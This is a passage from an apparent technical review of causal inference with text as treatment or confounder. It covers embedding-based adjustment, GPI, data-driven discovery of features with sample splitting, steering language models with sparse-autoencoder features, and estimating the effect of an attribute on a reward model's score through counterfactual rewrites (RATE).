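Their first test used Amazon reviews, with simulated "helpful" votes that depended on ten categories of words, such as internet slang. Each category served in turn as the attribute, and v contained between two and nine of the others. As v grew, σ² fell, ν² rose and the estimates moved closer to the truth, as the theory predicts. Since the full v was exactly the set of true confounders, the test shows that the estimator works when the analyst has the right variables, but not that an embedding would contain them.

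The second, more realistic test used Reddit posts by people taking one of two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide or tirzepatide. An earlier study had extracted from each post which drug the writer took and whether they lost more than 5% of their starting weight. A clinical trial of the two drugs provided a benchmark. Lin and colleagues tried several representations, including word categories, embeddings and health details that GPT-3.5 had extracted.

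Almost all the estimates had the same sign as the trial's result, but every 95% confidence interval included both that result and zero. The test therefore can't show that any representation recovered the effect, or even that there was an effect. Choosing the representation whose estimate came closest to the trial's result would mean choosing mostly by luck.

The diagnostics were sometimes informative. One embedding, MPNet, had a much larger ν² than the others. Compressing it to 200 numbers improved its overlap and moved its estimate inside the trial's confidence interval. But for several representations the estimated ν² was negative, which is impossible for an average of squares. Lin and colleagues attribute this to noise.

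They also deleted the drug names, body weights and words like "gain" and "loss" from the posts, to see how much leaving them out would matter. The resulting bound on the bias was too small to reverse the sign of their preferred estimate, which they call robust but noisy, though even a perfect representation of the text would not have removed the noise.

The posts are also an odd test of a method for text as treatment, because the treatment here was a drug. The posts served as a source of confounders, which makes this a case of text as control. The trial's patients had type 2 diabetes, which many of the Reddit users may not have had, so the trial's result may not be the true effect for those users.

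*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* responds to the trade-off by *residualising* the embedding, which means removing the information about the attribute before adjusting for what remains. Its simulations show large improvements over adjusting for the full embedding. But the procedure can remove confounders along with the attribute, which is the same objection Neubrander and colleagues raise to erasure.

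### GenAI-powered inference

Imai and Nakamura use a language model that produces the texts itself, so that they can read the representation from inside it. They call the method GenAI-powered inference, or GPI, and it has seven steps:

1. Ask an open language model to write a text, or give it an existing text and ask it to repeat the text exactly. Set the model so that the same input always produces the same output.
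2. Show each text to a randomly chosen respondent and record the response.
3. Code the attribute from the text.
4. Save the model's *internal representation*, the numbers it computes just before it produces each word.
5. Train a network to compress these numbers into a shorter list, the *deconfounder*, and to predict the response from that list. The network has separate branches for texts with and without the attribute.
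6. On different texts, estimate the propensity score from the deconfounder.
7. Combine the predictions and scores with the same doubly robust formula as above, always using models trained on other texts. This combination is called *double machine learning*.

The order of steps 5 and 6 matters. The usual network learns to predict the response and the attribute together, so its compressed list keeps whatever reveals the attribute, and the scores go to 0 or 1. In GPI, the compression depends only on the response. Among biographies that all mention military service, the mention doesn't help predict which ones voters prefer, so the deconfounder need not include it.

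But nothing makes the network discard the attribute either. The deconfounder in the simulations had 2,048 numbers, half as many as the representation it came from, which leaves plenty of room for the attribute. Imai and Nakamura (2026) stress in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* that the network must be carefully tuned so that it is large enough to keep what affects the response and small enough to drop the rest.

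The main assumption is separability. Imai and Nakamura also argue that the internal representation must contain every confounder in the text, because the model can compute the text from it. This is true of the full representation, which for Llama 3 has 4,096 numbers for each word or piece of a word. In practice, they keep only the numbers for the last word or piece, which are not guaranteed to contain every confounder. For confounders too complex for this smaller representation to capture, they suggest a sensitivity analysis and cite Lin and colleagues.

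In a study of censorship on the Chinese site Weibo, where posts were the source of confounders, Imai and Nakamura replaced the internal representation with ordinary embeddings. Embeddings from Qwen3, a recent model, gave broadly similar results, but those from the older Sentence-BERT reversed the sign of one effect. The true effects are unknown, but the comparison suggests that a good embedding may do almost as well as the internal representation, without making a model repeat every text.

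#### Simulations and real responses

Imai and Nakamura simulated responses to 4,000 biographies of politicians that Llama 3 had written. In the separable case, the attribute was whether a biography contained "military", "veteran" or "army", and the estimators were not directly given the confounders (topic and sentiment). The true effect was between 10 and 20 points. The table gives the average bias in this case, with the coverage of the 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

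| Method | Weak confounding | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.61 (0%) | 7.95 (0%) | 86.0 (0%) |
| TextCause's outcome model | 1.17 (12%) | 3.44 (5%) | 112 (0%) |
| TI-estimator | 0.58 (93%) | 2.09 (92%) | 208 (26%) |
| GPI, new texts | −0.33 (94%) | −1.07 (95%) | −14.6 (88%) |
| GPI, repeated texts | −0.26 (92%) | −1.05 (93%) | −15.1 (92%) |

GPI has the least bias throughout, but it isn't useful under strong confounding. Its bias there is about as large as the effect itself, and its coverage stays high only because the intervals are around 100 points wide.

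The simulations have other limits. Every trial used the same 4,000 biographies and varied only the random noise in the responses, so the results cover only one collection of texts. Imai and Nakamura tuned the design of GPI's network under weak confounding, but left more of the rival methods' settings at their defaults. The published root mean squared error of TextCause's outcome model is also smaller than its published bias under both weak and moderate confounding, which is impossible, so at least two of the published figures must be wrong.

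They then analysed real responses to biographies of congressional candidates and to the texts from Fong and Grimmer's two Hong Kong experiments. Effects are in points on a 0–100 scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Military background | Hong Kong, 2019 | Hong Kong, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on the coded arguments | – | 5.2 (1.8 to 8.6) | 2.7 (0.3 to 5.1) |
| GPI | 4.9 (1.9 to 8.6) | 6.2 (2.8 to 9.6) | 2.0 (−0.8 to 4.9) |
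| TextCause's outcome model | −4.3 (−4.3 to −4.2) | 26.6 (25.5 to 27.7) | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.0) |
| TI-estimator | 45.7 (33.7 to 57.7) | 24.4 (20.2 to 28.6) | 2.8 (−0.5 to 6.1) |

GPI's estimate for military background is plausible, unlike the TI-estimator's 45.7. But nobody knows the true effect, and because Imai and Nakamura don't report the unadjusted difference, readers can't see what the adjustment changed. Only 7% of the observations had one of the three keywords. A navy captain whose biography used none of them would count as having no military background.

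The Hong Kong experiments provide a better check because randomly combining the arguments had already removed most of the confounding. GPI agrees with the regression in both years. The other two methods are far from it in 2019 but close in 2020, when the TI-estimator is the closest of the three. Because little confounding remained, the experiments mainly test whether a method makes a sound comparison worse, and they are weaker evidence of whether it can correct a confounded one.

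### Two tests with different winners

Tierney and colleagues reached a different conclusion about language models. They turned their humility experiment into a benchmark by deliberately introducing confounding into a set of real arguments. In each of 100 datasets, the probability of including a text depended on how respectful readers had found it, so respectfulness became correlated with humility. They also raised the ratings of respectful texts and lowered those of disrespectful ones, and did the same for humble and arrogant texts to create a clear effect of humility. They measured the true effect by comparing each original text with its edited version.

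Almost every method was accurate before Tierney and colleagues strengthened the confounding, though TextCause's estimate for aggressiveness was already wrong. With the stronger confounding, adjusting only for the topic of the argument failed, but weighting texts by propensity scores from a bag of words was accurate for all six outcomes. TextCause's estimates were close to zero for every outcome, and the TI-estimator's were similar to the unadjusted difference.

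They blame failures of positivity, but their figures only partly support this. With the bag of words, 83% of propensity scores were between 0.1 and 0.9. With the TI-estimator, the share was 67% for aggressiveness but 85% and 83% for the two measures of persuasiveness, and it failed on those too. Its estimates resembled the unadjusted difference, which suggests that the representation had lost the confounder, a problem they also mention. They had no propensity scores to examine for TextCause, so they inferred from its near-zero estimates that its representation encoded humility.

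Imai and Nakamura found that GPI outperforms TextCause and the TI-estimator, and Tierney and colleagues found that a bag of words also outperforms both. These results are compatible because neither study tested the other's best-performing method.

| | Tierney and colleagues | Imai and Nakamura |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Arguments that people wrote and edited | Biographies that Llama 3 wrote |
| Attribute | Humility | Three keywords |
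| Confounders | Respectfulness | Topic and sentiment |
| Outcomes | Real ratings, partly altered | Simulated |
| Most accurate method | Bag-of-words weighting | GPI |
| Not tested | GPI | Bag of words |

In both sets of tests, however, TextCause's network and the TI-estimator were unreliable under strong confounding. This shared result is somewhat more convincing because the tests used different texts, attributes and confounders. They also used different methods to estimate the TI-estimator's propensity scores. Tierney and colleagues used a random forest, while Imai and Nakamura used the method that Gui and Veitch recommend.

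Neither test evaluated TextCause exactly as Pryzant and colleagues describe it. Both left out the label correction, which wasn't needed because the labels were already right. Both also trained the network to predict the attribute as well as the outcome. That task is in Pryzant and colleagues' published code but not in their paper's formula, and it encourages the leakage that the critics complain about. The results are a good reason not to use the code with its default settings.

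Tierney and colleagues conclude more broadly that bigger language models aren't always better. Their evidence comes from DistilBERT, which has 66 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They didn't test a stronger model, where the danger they describe may well be worse because the model would detect humility more easily.

A bag of words isn't safer in general. It probably succeeded on the humility texts because word counts reveal respectfulness fairly well and humility only imperfectly. In the biographies, the attribute was the presence of "military", "veteran" or "army", so a bag of words would contain the attribute itself. Almost every propensity score would then be close to 0 or 1 unless the researcher masked those words first. Bag-of-words methods also disagreed on the humility texts. Weighting worked but predicting the outcome from the same word counts didn't, and a researcher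 without a benchmark wouldn't have known which to believe.

GPI might not work well for humility, because Tierney and colleagues define humility partly as respect for other people's views, which makes separability doubtful. The question could be settled with fairly little work, since Tierney and colleagues have published their data and GPI can work with existing texts. Someone would need to have an open model repeat the arguments and then apply both GPI and bag-of-words weighting to the same 100 datasets.

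### Is the key assumption untestable?

Tierney and colleagues also object to GPI in principle. They say it depends on the confounding having fewer dimensions than the treatment inside the language model, and that nobody can test this because language models are black boxes.

This doesn't match the current version of the method. In their June 2026 revision, Imai and Nakamura assume that the confounding features have far fewer dimensions than the text, not than the attribute. The attribute is a single yes-or-no variable, so requiring the confounding features to have fewer dimensions than that would rule out any confounding. Tierney and colleagues cited the 2024 version, which may have been less clear.

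The objection is more serious for separability, which Imai and Nakamura call their key assumption. They suggest looking for extreme propensity scores, testing edits that change only the attribute, and calculating the *independence-of-support score*. This score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the deconfounder's range of values differs between texts with and without the attribute.

The two statistical checks detected real problems. When Imai and Nakamura made separability fail in their simulations, GPI's propensity scores for texts without the attribute clustered near 0. In the study of military background, the independence-of-support score was 0.10 for GPI and 0.41 for the two older methods, whose propensity scores were all below 0.01 or above 0.99. In the Hong Kong experiments, the older methods scored 0.28 in the year when their estimates were far off and 0.07 in the year when their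 estimates were close.

Both checks detect a deconfounder that contains too much. One that has lost the confounders would pass easily, as the TI-estimator nearly did for persuasiveness in the humility benchmark. Editing the texts can reveal that kind of failure, but it requires a new experiment and an editor who changes only the attribute being studied. A researcher who can arrange both could estimate the effect directly from the edited pairs.

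Imai and Nakamura used an easier check in the Weibo study. They measured one confounder, the share of a post's words that are associated with censorship, and added it to the adjustment. If the deconfounder already contained this information, the estimates should hardly change, and in the full sample they changed by 1% to 8%. This is reassuring about that confounder, but the check can't detect confounders that nobody has thought to measure, which learned representations are supposed to handle.

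## Finding the attribute from the data

In the studies so far, researchers chose the attribute before they estimated its effect. Sometimes they can't, because they don't know what readers notice. A campaign with a thousand biographies may want an algorithm to search the texts and the ratings for whatever matters to voters. The effect that the study estimates then depends partly on the data, which causes problems that don't arise when the attribute is fixed in advance.

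### Ten features of a candidate's biography

Fong and Grimmer (2016), in *Discovery of Treatments from Text Corpora*, ran the survey of candidate biographies that Imai and Nakamura later reused. They took the 1,246 biographies from Wikipedia and removed names and other identifying details. Their 1,886 respondents gave 5,303 ratings, averaging 62.3 out of 100.

The algorithm, called the *supervised Indian buffet process*, looks for features that explain both the words and the ratings of the texts. Each feature makes certain words more common and raises or lowers the rating by a fixed amount. A text either has a feature or lacks it, regardless of its other features, just as a diner at a buffet can take any combination of dishes. A topic model would be less suitable because a text's topic shares add up to one, so nobody can raise one share and hold all the others constant.

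Fong and Grimmer settled on ten features, partly by statistical fit and partly by their own judgement of which sets made sense. They then wrote labels for the features after looking at the most typical words. These are the five effects they give figures for:

| Some typical words | Label | Effect on rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| enlisted, army, assigned | Military experience | +4.00 | 1.53 to 6.45 |
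| combat, medal, Marine Corps | Military record | +3.21 | 1.34 to 5.12 |
| PhD, director, policy | Advanced degree | +2.43 | 0.49 to 4.38 |
| elected, seat, committee | Political experience | −2.26 | −4.26 to −0.24 |
| juris doctor, law school, law firm | Legal experience | −2.34 | −4.28 to −0.29 |

Each figure is the change in rating when a biography has the feature and the other nine stay the same, assuming that the effects add up. Two of the features concern military service, so it has no single figure, and a biography with both would gain 7.2 points. GPI's estimate of 4.9 points for a military background came from the same experiment but used three keywords, fixed in advance, to define the attribute.

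The 2016 paper includes a proof that randomly assigning texts to readers is enough to identify such effects. The proof assumes that any given reader would respond the same way to two biographies with the same ten features, so nothing else in the text can confound the comparison. This is hard to believe for real biographies, and Fong and Grimmer acknowledge that their list omits many features of a candidate's background. If biographies that mention medals also tend to be longer, the 3.21 points may include an effect of length. In their later article on latent treatments, Fong and Grimmer corrected the claim and showed that randomising texts is not enough on its own.

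### Why discovery needs separate data

Fong and Grimmer used 2,651 of the ratings to find the features and the other 2,652 to estimate their effects. Egami and colleagues explain what goes wrong if researchers use the same responses for both.

Suppose Ann reads the biography of a lawyer who went to a state university. If the other readers give lawyers low ratings, the algorithm may create a feature for legal experience, which Ann's text has. If those readers had received different biographies, the algorithm might have created a feature for state universities instead. Ann's treatment would then have been different, although she read the same text and gave it the same rating. Her potential outcome "with the attribute" depends on which texts other people got. This violates the assumption that a reader's response depends only on that reader's own text, even if no reader influenced another.

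Egami and colleagues show the consequence with four people who answer an open question, so the text is the outcome. Persons 1 and 2 will write about candidates' morals if treated and taxes if not. Persons 3 and 4 will write about polarisation if treated and immigration if not. An analyst creates one category for each subject that comes up. If the experimenter treats persons 1 and 2, the categories are morals and immigration. If the experimenter treats persons 3 and 4, they are taxes and polarisation. Treating any other pair produces all four categories. An estimator's bias is the gap between its average over all possible assignments and the truth, but here the assignments produce estimates of different things, so the estimates can't be meaningfully averaged.

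*Overfitting* is a separate danger. Suppose an algorithm proposes 20 unrelated features, none of which affects the ratings. The chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The largest of the 20 estimates will average about 1.9 standard errors above zero, but the same feature's estimate in new data will average zero. The problem is worse with texts than with ordinary survey data, because texts can be coded in so many ways and because people can easily think of a reason for a pattern once they have seen it.

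### Splitting the sample

The remedy for both problems is to fix the coding rule on one part of the data and estimate effects on the other. Egami and colleagues recommend these steps:

1. Divide the texts and responses at random into a training set and a test set. Put the test set away before doing anything else, including routine cleaning of the text.
2. Search the training set for a coding rule, trying as many as you like.
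3. Read texts from the training set, label the features and check that the labels fit. Then fix the rule, the labels and the planned analysis.
4. Apply the rule to the test set and estimate the effects. Do this only once.
5. Read texts from the test set to check that the labels still fit, but don't change them.

Egami and colleagues added a sixth step in their 2018 preprint, which is to repeat the study on a new sample if possible.

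When the text is the treatment, the algorithm uses the ratings to help find features, but in step 4 it must code the test texts from their words alone. Fong and Grimmer therefore remove the part of the model that links features to ratings before they apply it to the test set.

Splitting the data usually makes estimates less precise. With half the data, a confidence interval is about 41% wider. Researchers with plenty of texts can divide them differently. Egami and colleagues used only 10% of their 113,424 consumer complaints for training, because about 11,000 were enough for discovery.

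Swapping the two parts and averaging the results would use all the data for estimation, but the average has no clear meaning if each part produces its own attribute. Gui and Veitch can average across their five parts because every part is used to estimate the same effect. A researcher who has read one half to choose labels also can't forget it before reading the other.

A different split can therefore lead to a different attribute. Egami and colleagues tested this in the 2018 preprint by repeatedly fitting a 20-topic model to random samples from 13,246 political blog posts and looking for the topics closest to "Obama" and "war". The share of text on these topics was reasonably stable across samples of 5,000 posts but much less stable across samples of 1,000. This instability doesn't bias any single study, because each estimate is valid for the rule that produced it, but two teams with the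 same data may answer different questions.

#### An experiment on immigration

Egami and colleagues applied the procedure to a survey experiment in which the text was the outcome. Respondents read about a 28-year-old man convicted of entering the United States illegally. In one version, he had never been in prison. In the other, he had served two prison sentences, one for a violent crime, and had been deported once. Respondents said whether he should go to prison and explained why.

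| Run | Respondents | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone survey, 2000 | 1,300 | 10 |
| Online, summer 2017 | 1,299 | 8 |
| Online, September 2017 | 1,094 | 11 |

The researchers had expected to stop after the second run. They had sorted its topics under three headings (prison, deportation and permission to stay), but they found after opening the test set that some labels were inaccurate. Writing new labels then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they paid for a third run. This time, two team members labelled the topics separately and agreed on a final list before looking at the test set.

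In the third run, respondents who read about the criminal record wrote more about maximum punishment, deportation and sending the man back. The other respondents more often wrote that he should be able to stay or that it depended on the circumstances. The other two runs gave similar results, even though their topics were different. This agreement is more convincing than any single run because it suggests that the finding doesn't depend on a particular coding rule.

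### The maximally influential feature

Fong and Grimmer's algorithm produces a list of features, while Wibisono and Wang search for a single one, the *maximally influential feature*, which has the largest effect on the outcome of any feature the search allows.

Each candidate feature is a score f, like the formality score for course descriptions, and its effect is again the difference between a *feature-on policy* and a *feature-off policy*. If π is the average score among texts that share the same context and the same remaining properties, the two policies weight those texts by

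feature on: f / π

feature off: (1 − f) / (1 − π).

In the earlier example, three descriptions with formality scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 attracted 30, 40 and 50 students. The weighted average enrolment was therefore 34.7 with formality on and 45.3 with it off.

To compare features, Wibisono and Wang multiply this difference by π(1 − π), which gives little weight to groups of texts where the feature is almost always on or almost always off. The result has a simple form. Let m be the average outcome in a group of similar texts. The feature-on average is E[fY]/π and the feature-off average is (m − E[fY])/(1 − π), so

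π(1 − π) × (on − off) = (1 − π) × E[fY] − π × (m − E[fY])

= E[fY] − π × m

= E[f × (Y − m)].

For the three descriptions, m is 40, and the average of f × (Y − m) is (−9 + 0 + 1)/3 = −2.67. Multiplying the difference of −10.67 by 0.5 × 0.5 gives the same number.

The algorithm first predicts m from what the text is about and from its context, such as the course's subject and level. It then trains a neural network to choose the scores f that maximize the average of f × (Y − m). Here it would reverse the scores and find informality, with a value of +2.67.

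Wibisono and Wang prove that if nothing else restricts the scores, the best choice gives the highest allowed score to every text that is expected to do better than similar texts, and the lowest to the rest. The "feature" is then just being a successful text, which doesn't help an instructor. The search is informative only if the analyst restricts it. The analyst can limit it to style, so that the result can't be advice to teach another subject. The analyst can also fix the average score, which is called the *budget*. A small budget leads to a narrow feature, such as an exclamation mark, and a large one to a broader feature.

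#### What the limits on the score guarantee

Every score has to stay between a small number ε and 1 − ε, which keeps the weights finite but also shrinks the effect. If formal and informal texts are equally common and have average outcomes of 60 and 50, scores of 0.9 for formal texts and 0.1 for informal texts give weighted averages of 59 and 51, a difference of 8 instead of 10. Labels that are right 90% of the time shrink the effect by the same factor.

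The limits ensure that π can't be 0 or 1, but they don't ensure that every description has another to be compared with. If only one description has a certain combination of content and other properties, both policies choose it every time, so it contributes zero to the effect. The formula still gives a result, even though the data contain no information about what formality would do to that description.

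#### When the feature is a bundle

Strictly, isolating the effect of formality requires holding everything else in the text constant, including length, directness and politeness. What must be held constant changes with each feature the algorithm tries, so this would require estimating a new m each time. Wibisono and Wang instead use one description of the content for every feature. This requires a balance assumption that, among texts with the same content and context, whether a text is labeled formal carries no information about its other properties.

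Suppose the assumption fails because 80% of formal descriptions are long, but only 20% of informal ones are. Long descriptions reduce enrolment from 50 students to 40, and formality has no effect. Formal descriptions then average 42 students and informal ones 48. If formal descriptions score 0.9, informal ones score 0.1, and there are equal numbers of each, the policies give averages of 42.6 and 47.4. Formality therefore appears to reduce enrolment by 4.8 students, though the difference is entirely due to length.

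Wibisono and Wang acknowledge that the result is then the effect of a "bundled policy". This effect is still meaningful if the context includes everything that influences both the writing and the enrolment. But like a natural effect, it applies to replacing descriptions, not to editing one to make it more formal.

The search also makes bundles more likely, because it keeps whatever raises the objective. If brevity and informality both attract students, a score that combines them will usually beat a score for either one. An algorithm that maximizes the effect therefore favors bundles, whereas a researcher who chooses the attribute in advance may end up with one by accident.

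#### Nudging and the tests

Wibisono and Wang turn a feature into advice by *nudging* texts towards it. They represent a text as an embedding, calculate which small change to the embedding would raise its score on the feature fastest, make that change, and repeat. A decoder then turns the new embedding back into words.

The algorithm was tested on comments from an online forum, with simulated outcomes that depended on whether a comment was formal. On comments outside its training data, the feature it found scored 1.4, where a perfect division into formal and informal would score 2.0. The best division by topic scored only 0.24, because formal and informal comments occur on every topic. Ten nudges raised the comments' average formality, as measured by a separate classifier, from about 0.2 to nearly 1. In a test with toxic comments, nudging lowered average toxicity from about 0.9 to 0.1.

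These tests show that the method can find an attribute that drives the outcome. They don't show what it would find with real readers, whose responses depend on many entangled attributes. The course catalogue is only an illustration, and nobody measured responses to the nudged texts.

Separating style from content also proved difficult. In short invented reviews, two existing style embeddings could be used to predict whether a review was about food or drink with 97% and 96% accuracy. The new method reduced that accuracy to 52%, close to chance. But with 20,000 real news headlines, the "style" it learned was mostly the grammatical structure of the sentence.

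### Steering a model towards a feature

*Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* describes a way to find candidate attributes inside a language model and then write texts that vary in them. The method uses *sparse autoencoders*, which split a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many of these features have a published description, such as "insults".

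The researchers start with texts that already have labels, such as civil and uncivil comments at council meetings. They look for features whose activity differs between the two groups and helps predict the label, then manually choose the ones that seem relevant. Each chosen feature is a hypothesis about what makes a comment uncivil.

Next, they ask a language model to reply to a text, and they *steer* it by adding the feature's direction d to the model's activity a at every step:

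new activity = a + α × (size of a) × d.

A larger α should make the feature stronger in the reply, but as α increases, steering often has no effect at first and then a sudden one. The researchers therefore measure how strong the feature is in the reply.

One of their examples shows why steered texts still need adjustment. A resident has asked the council to ban leaf blowers, and the model replies as a council member, steered by the feature for insults. With α at 0, the reply thanks the resident and supports a city-wide ban. At 0.2, it is still polite but opposes the ban. It becomes insulting only at 0.5, where it still opposes the ban. Each reply is a single sample, so chance may explain the change of position. But if steering towards insults usually produces opposition too, comparing the replies would mix the effects of both.

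The researchers adjust for such differences using a residualised embedding of each reply. They either predict each number in the embedding from the attribute and subtract the prediction, or drop the *first principal component*, the direction in which the embeddings vary most. When steering is strong, that direction tends to be the attribute.

The test used 607,500 replies generated by three language models. It compared the 20% of replies in which a feature was strongest with the 20% in which it was weakest, using simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5. The table gives the average size of the error.

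| Model | Features | Full embedding | Each number residualised | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | Steer well | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 | Steer well | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Steer well | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 | Steer poorly | 2.33 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 | Steer poorly | 1.76 | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Steer poorly | 1.78 | 379 | 0.80 |

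With an error of 4 on an effect of 5, the naive estimate is barely better than guessing zero, which would be off by 5. The error is probably this large because the method compares the parts of the outcome and the attribute that the embedding doesn't predict, and the embedding predicts nearly all of the attribute. Residualising removes at least about two thirds of the error for features that steer well. It usually helps for the others too, but the first version can break down completely, as in the result of 379.

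However, the simulation favoured residualising because the researchers generated the outcomes from the residualised embeddings. Anything that residualising removed therefore could not affect the outcomes, so the test could not detect any harm from removing confounders.

A theorem in the paper limits the bias to 2Lδ, where L is how sharply the response changes with the rest of the text, and δ is how much the rest of the text still differs between the two groups after adjustment. Residualising too much raises δ, and so raises this limit. A researcher can't observe δ, so the theorem doesn't show how large the bias could be in a given study.

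### From a direction to a word

An algorithm returns a set of weights or a direction in an embedding, and a person then gives it the name that readers of the study will remember. Fong and Grimmer's feature for advanced degrees has "PhD" and "master" among its ten most typical words, but also "director", "president", "policy" and "public". Voters may have liked the candidates' degrees or their leadership experience. Another of the ten features has "bronze", "Germany", "Yale", "football" and "maternal" among its typical words and is hard to name at all.

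The study of consumer complaints by Egami and colleagues shows how much a result can depend on which features are found in the data. The published article reports five features and finds that "detailed" complaints are less likely to get a prompt response. The 2018 preprint reported eight features in the same collection and found that "detailed" complaints were more likely to get one. The words typical of "detailed" complaints were similar both times, including "letter", "request" and the rows of x's that replace personal details.

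One possible explanation is that the preprint's list had a separate feature for debt collection, where responses were slow, and the later list didn't. If complaints about debt collectors often mention letters and requests, leaving out that feature would make detail look harmful. Egami and colleagues suggest that banks need more time for detailed complaints because they have to handle them case by case. But a positive effect would have been just as easy to explain, by saying that detail gives a bank what it needs to respond.

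Egami and colleagues call the match between label and feature *label fidelity*, and describe a faithful label as one that minimises readers' surprise when they turn from the label to the texts. They warn that broad labels are tempting because they make findings sound more important. Reading the highest-scoring texts is a weak check on a label, since almost any group of texts has something in common, so automated searches for the biases of reward models also need a better check.

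A stronger test is to give the label and a short definition to coders who haven't seen the training texts, and have them code fresh texts without seeing the scores or the outcomes. Suppose they do this for 1,000 new complaints, with these invented results:

| Algorithm's feature | Coders say "detailed" | Complaints | Timely reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Yes | 200 | 50% |
| Present | No | 200 | 50% |
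| Absent | Yes | 200 | 60% |
| Absent | No | 400 | 60% |

The feature the algorithm found also predicts timely replies in new data, but "detailed" is the wrong name for it. Complaints with the feature get a timely reply 10 percentage points less often than those without it. Complaints that the coders call detailed get one only 1.7 points less often than the others (55.0% against 56.7%), and among complaints with the same value of the feature, detail makes no difference.

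Even if the coders had agreed with the algorithm every time, the feature could still combine detail with whatever usually accompanies it. To test this, researchers can have an editor add detail to new complaints without changing anything else, then collect new responses. If the algorithm's score rises but the replies don't change, the effect probably came from something else in the feature. If only the replies change, detail matters to readers but isn't what the algorithm found.

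## Measuring what a reward model rewards by rewriting responses

A reward model usually gives a response y to a prompt x the same score, R(x, y), every time, so a researcher can score two versions of a response and subtract one score from the other. This is harder with human readers, because a voter who has read one biography of a candidate can't read a second version as if they hadn't read the first.

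Most of the assumptions behind experiments with human readers hold automatically for a reward model. The model scores each response separately, so one text can't affect another's score. Nothing can confound the assignment of texts to readers, because every text goes to the same model. Consistency and positivity hold for exact texts, since the model will score any text. The researcher doesn't need a sample of readers, because the question is about this one model. Some of this changes when a general-purpose language model judges which of two responses is better, because its answer can vary between runs and its verdict on one response depends on the other.

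Researchers still have to define the attribute, label it correctly, decide what to hold fixed and choose a collection of prompts and responses to average over. The attribute also has to be separable from the rest of the text. The main difficulty is writing the texts that make up the missing half of the data, which in studies of people consists of reactions.

### From the naive comparison to a single rewrite

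Reber and colleagues use the term "naive estimate" for the natural effect of an attribute on the reward. For sentiment, this estimate includes the effect of any typos that are more common in negative responses.

An obvious improvement is to have a language model rewrite each response, with an instruction to reverse the sentiment and change nothing else. The effect on each response is then

with the attribute: R(original) − R(rewrite)

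without the attribute: R(rewrite) − R(original).

The rewriter in their study, GPT-4o, was good at reversing sentiment, but it also corrected spelling mistakes that it had been told to leave alone. Such *off-target changes* produce an error:

error = R(rewrite) − R(perfect counterfactual).

Nobody can calculate this error, because that would require the perfect counterfactual, which the rewriter failed to produce. But a researcher can check for it by rewriting the rewrites to restore each response's original sentiment. If the rewriter had changed only sentiment, the rewards would return to their original values, but they did not in HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with an AI assistant.

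### Rewriting the rewrite

The method that Reber and colleagues propose, RATE, leaves the original out of the comparison. It compares the rewrite with the *double rewrite*, the text that results from rewriting the rewrite back:

with the attribute: R(double rewrite) − R(rewrite)

without the attribute: R(rewrite) − R(double rewrite).

Averaging these differences over the responses with the attribute gives the treated-only effect, averaging over those without it gives the untreated-only effect, and averaging over all responses gives the whole-collection effect.

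To see why this can work, split the rest of the text into K, which the rewriter always keeps, such as the topic, and M, which it may change, such as the spelling. The proof has two main assumptions:

1. Every rewrite draws its M from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the attribute.
2. M adds to the reward separately, so that R = a(Z, K) + c(M) for a given prompt.

Take a response with the attribute, and let its rest be k and m. The rewrite has k and m₁, and the double rewrite has k and m₂. Then

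R(original) − R(rewrite) = a(1, k) − a(0, k) + c(m) − c(m₁)

R(double rewrite) − R(rewrite) = a(1, k) − a(0, k) + c(m₂) − c(m₁).

Both lines contain the effect we want, a(1, k) − a(0, k). The single rewrite adds the difference between the original's spelling and the rewriter's, which can be large. In RATE, m₁ and m₂ come from the same distribution, so c(m₂) − c(m₁) is zero on average.

In an invented example, a reward model gives 5 points to a positive response and 4 to a negative one, and takes off 3 points for typos. The negative responses in the collection have typos, and the rewriter always fixes them.

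| Original | Reward | Rewrite | Double rewrite | Effect, single rewrite | Effect, RATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, no typos | 5 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative, typos | 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With equal numbers of each, the naive estimate is 4 points, the single rewrite gives 2.5, and RATE gives the correct answer, 1.

The single rewrite fails here only because the typos are unevenly spread. If the positive responses had typos too, they would score 2, and the single rewrite would give an effect of −2 for them and +4 for the negative ones. The average would be 1 again, although both estimates would be badly wrong. Editing errors in the humility experiment by Tierney and colleagues partly cancelled for the same reason.

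### Errors that don't cancel

Suppose the rewriter also adds a useful example, worth 2 points, whenever it makes a response positive, and removes the example whenever it makes a response negative. The positive response then scores 5, 4 and 7, and the negative one scores 1, 7 and 4. RATE estimates an effect of 3 points for both, and neither more data nor further rewriting would reduce that estimate.

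The HH-RLHF samples that Reber and colleagues print suggest that this happens. One response lists what a degree in criminal justice "is able to" do. The negative rewrite changes this to what it is "unable to" do, and the reward falls from 0.107 to 0.039. The double rewrite restores the positive version, and the reward returns to 0.109. The loss of the original's information may explain the drop better than the negative tone does, but RATE would count the whole drop as an effect of sentiment.

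Another sample shows an error that RATE does handle. The original reply asks the user what "task rabbit" means and scores 0.077. The positive rewrite explains what Task Rabbit is and scores 0.108. The double rewrite is negative again but keeps the explanation, and it scores 0.094. Comparing the original with the positive rewrite would attribute 0.031 of reward to sentiment, though much of that difference comes from the explanation. RATE compares the two rewrites instead and attributes 0.014 to sentiment.

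The first assumption also fails if the text drifts a little further with each rewrite. The rewrite usually starts from a person's prose and the double rewrite from a machine's, so the two may not have the same distribution. If every double rewrite scores half a point too low, the treated-only effect will be half a point too low and the untreated-only effect half a point too high. These errors cancel in the whole-collection effect if the two groups are the same size.

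A failure of additivity may do less harm. Suppose positive sentiment adds 1 point to the reward for a clean response but only half a point for one full of typos. RATE estimates the effect as 1 point for every response because it compares only clean texts. This estimate is wrong for the original collection, but it is still an isolated effect for the distribution of rewritten texts. A developer whose reward model will score only machine-written responses might prefer this estimate.

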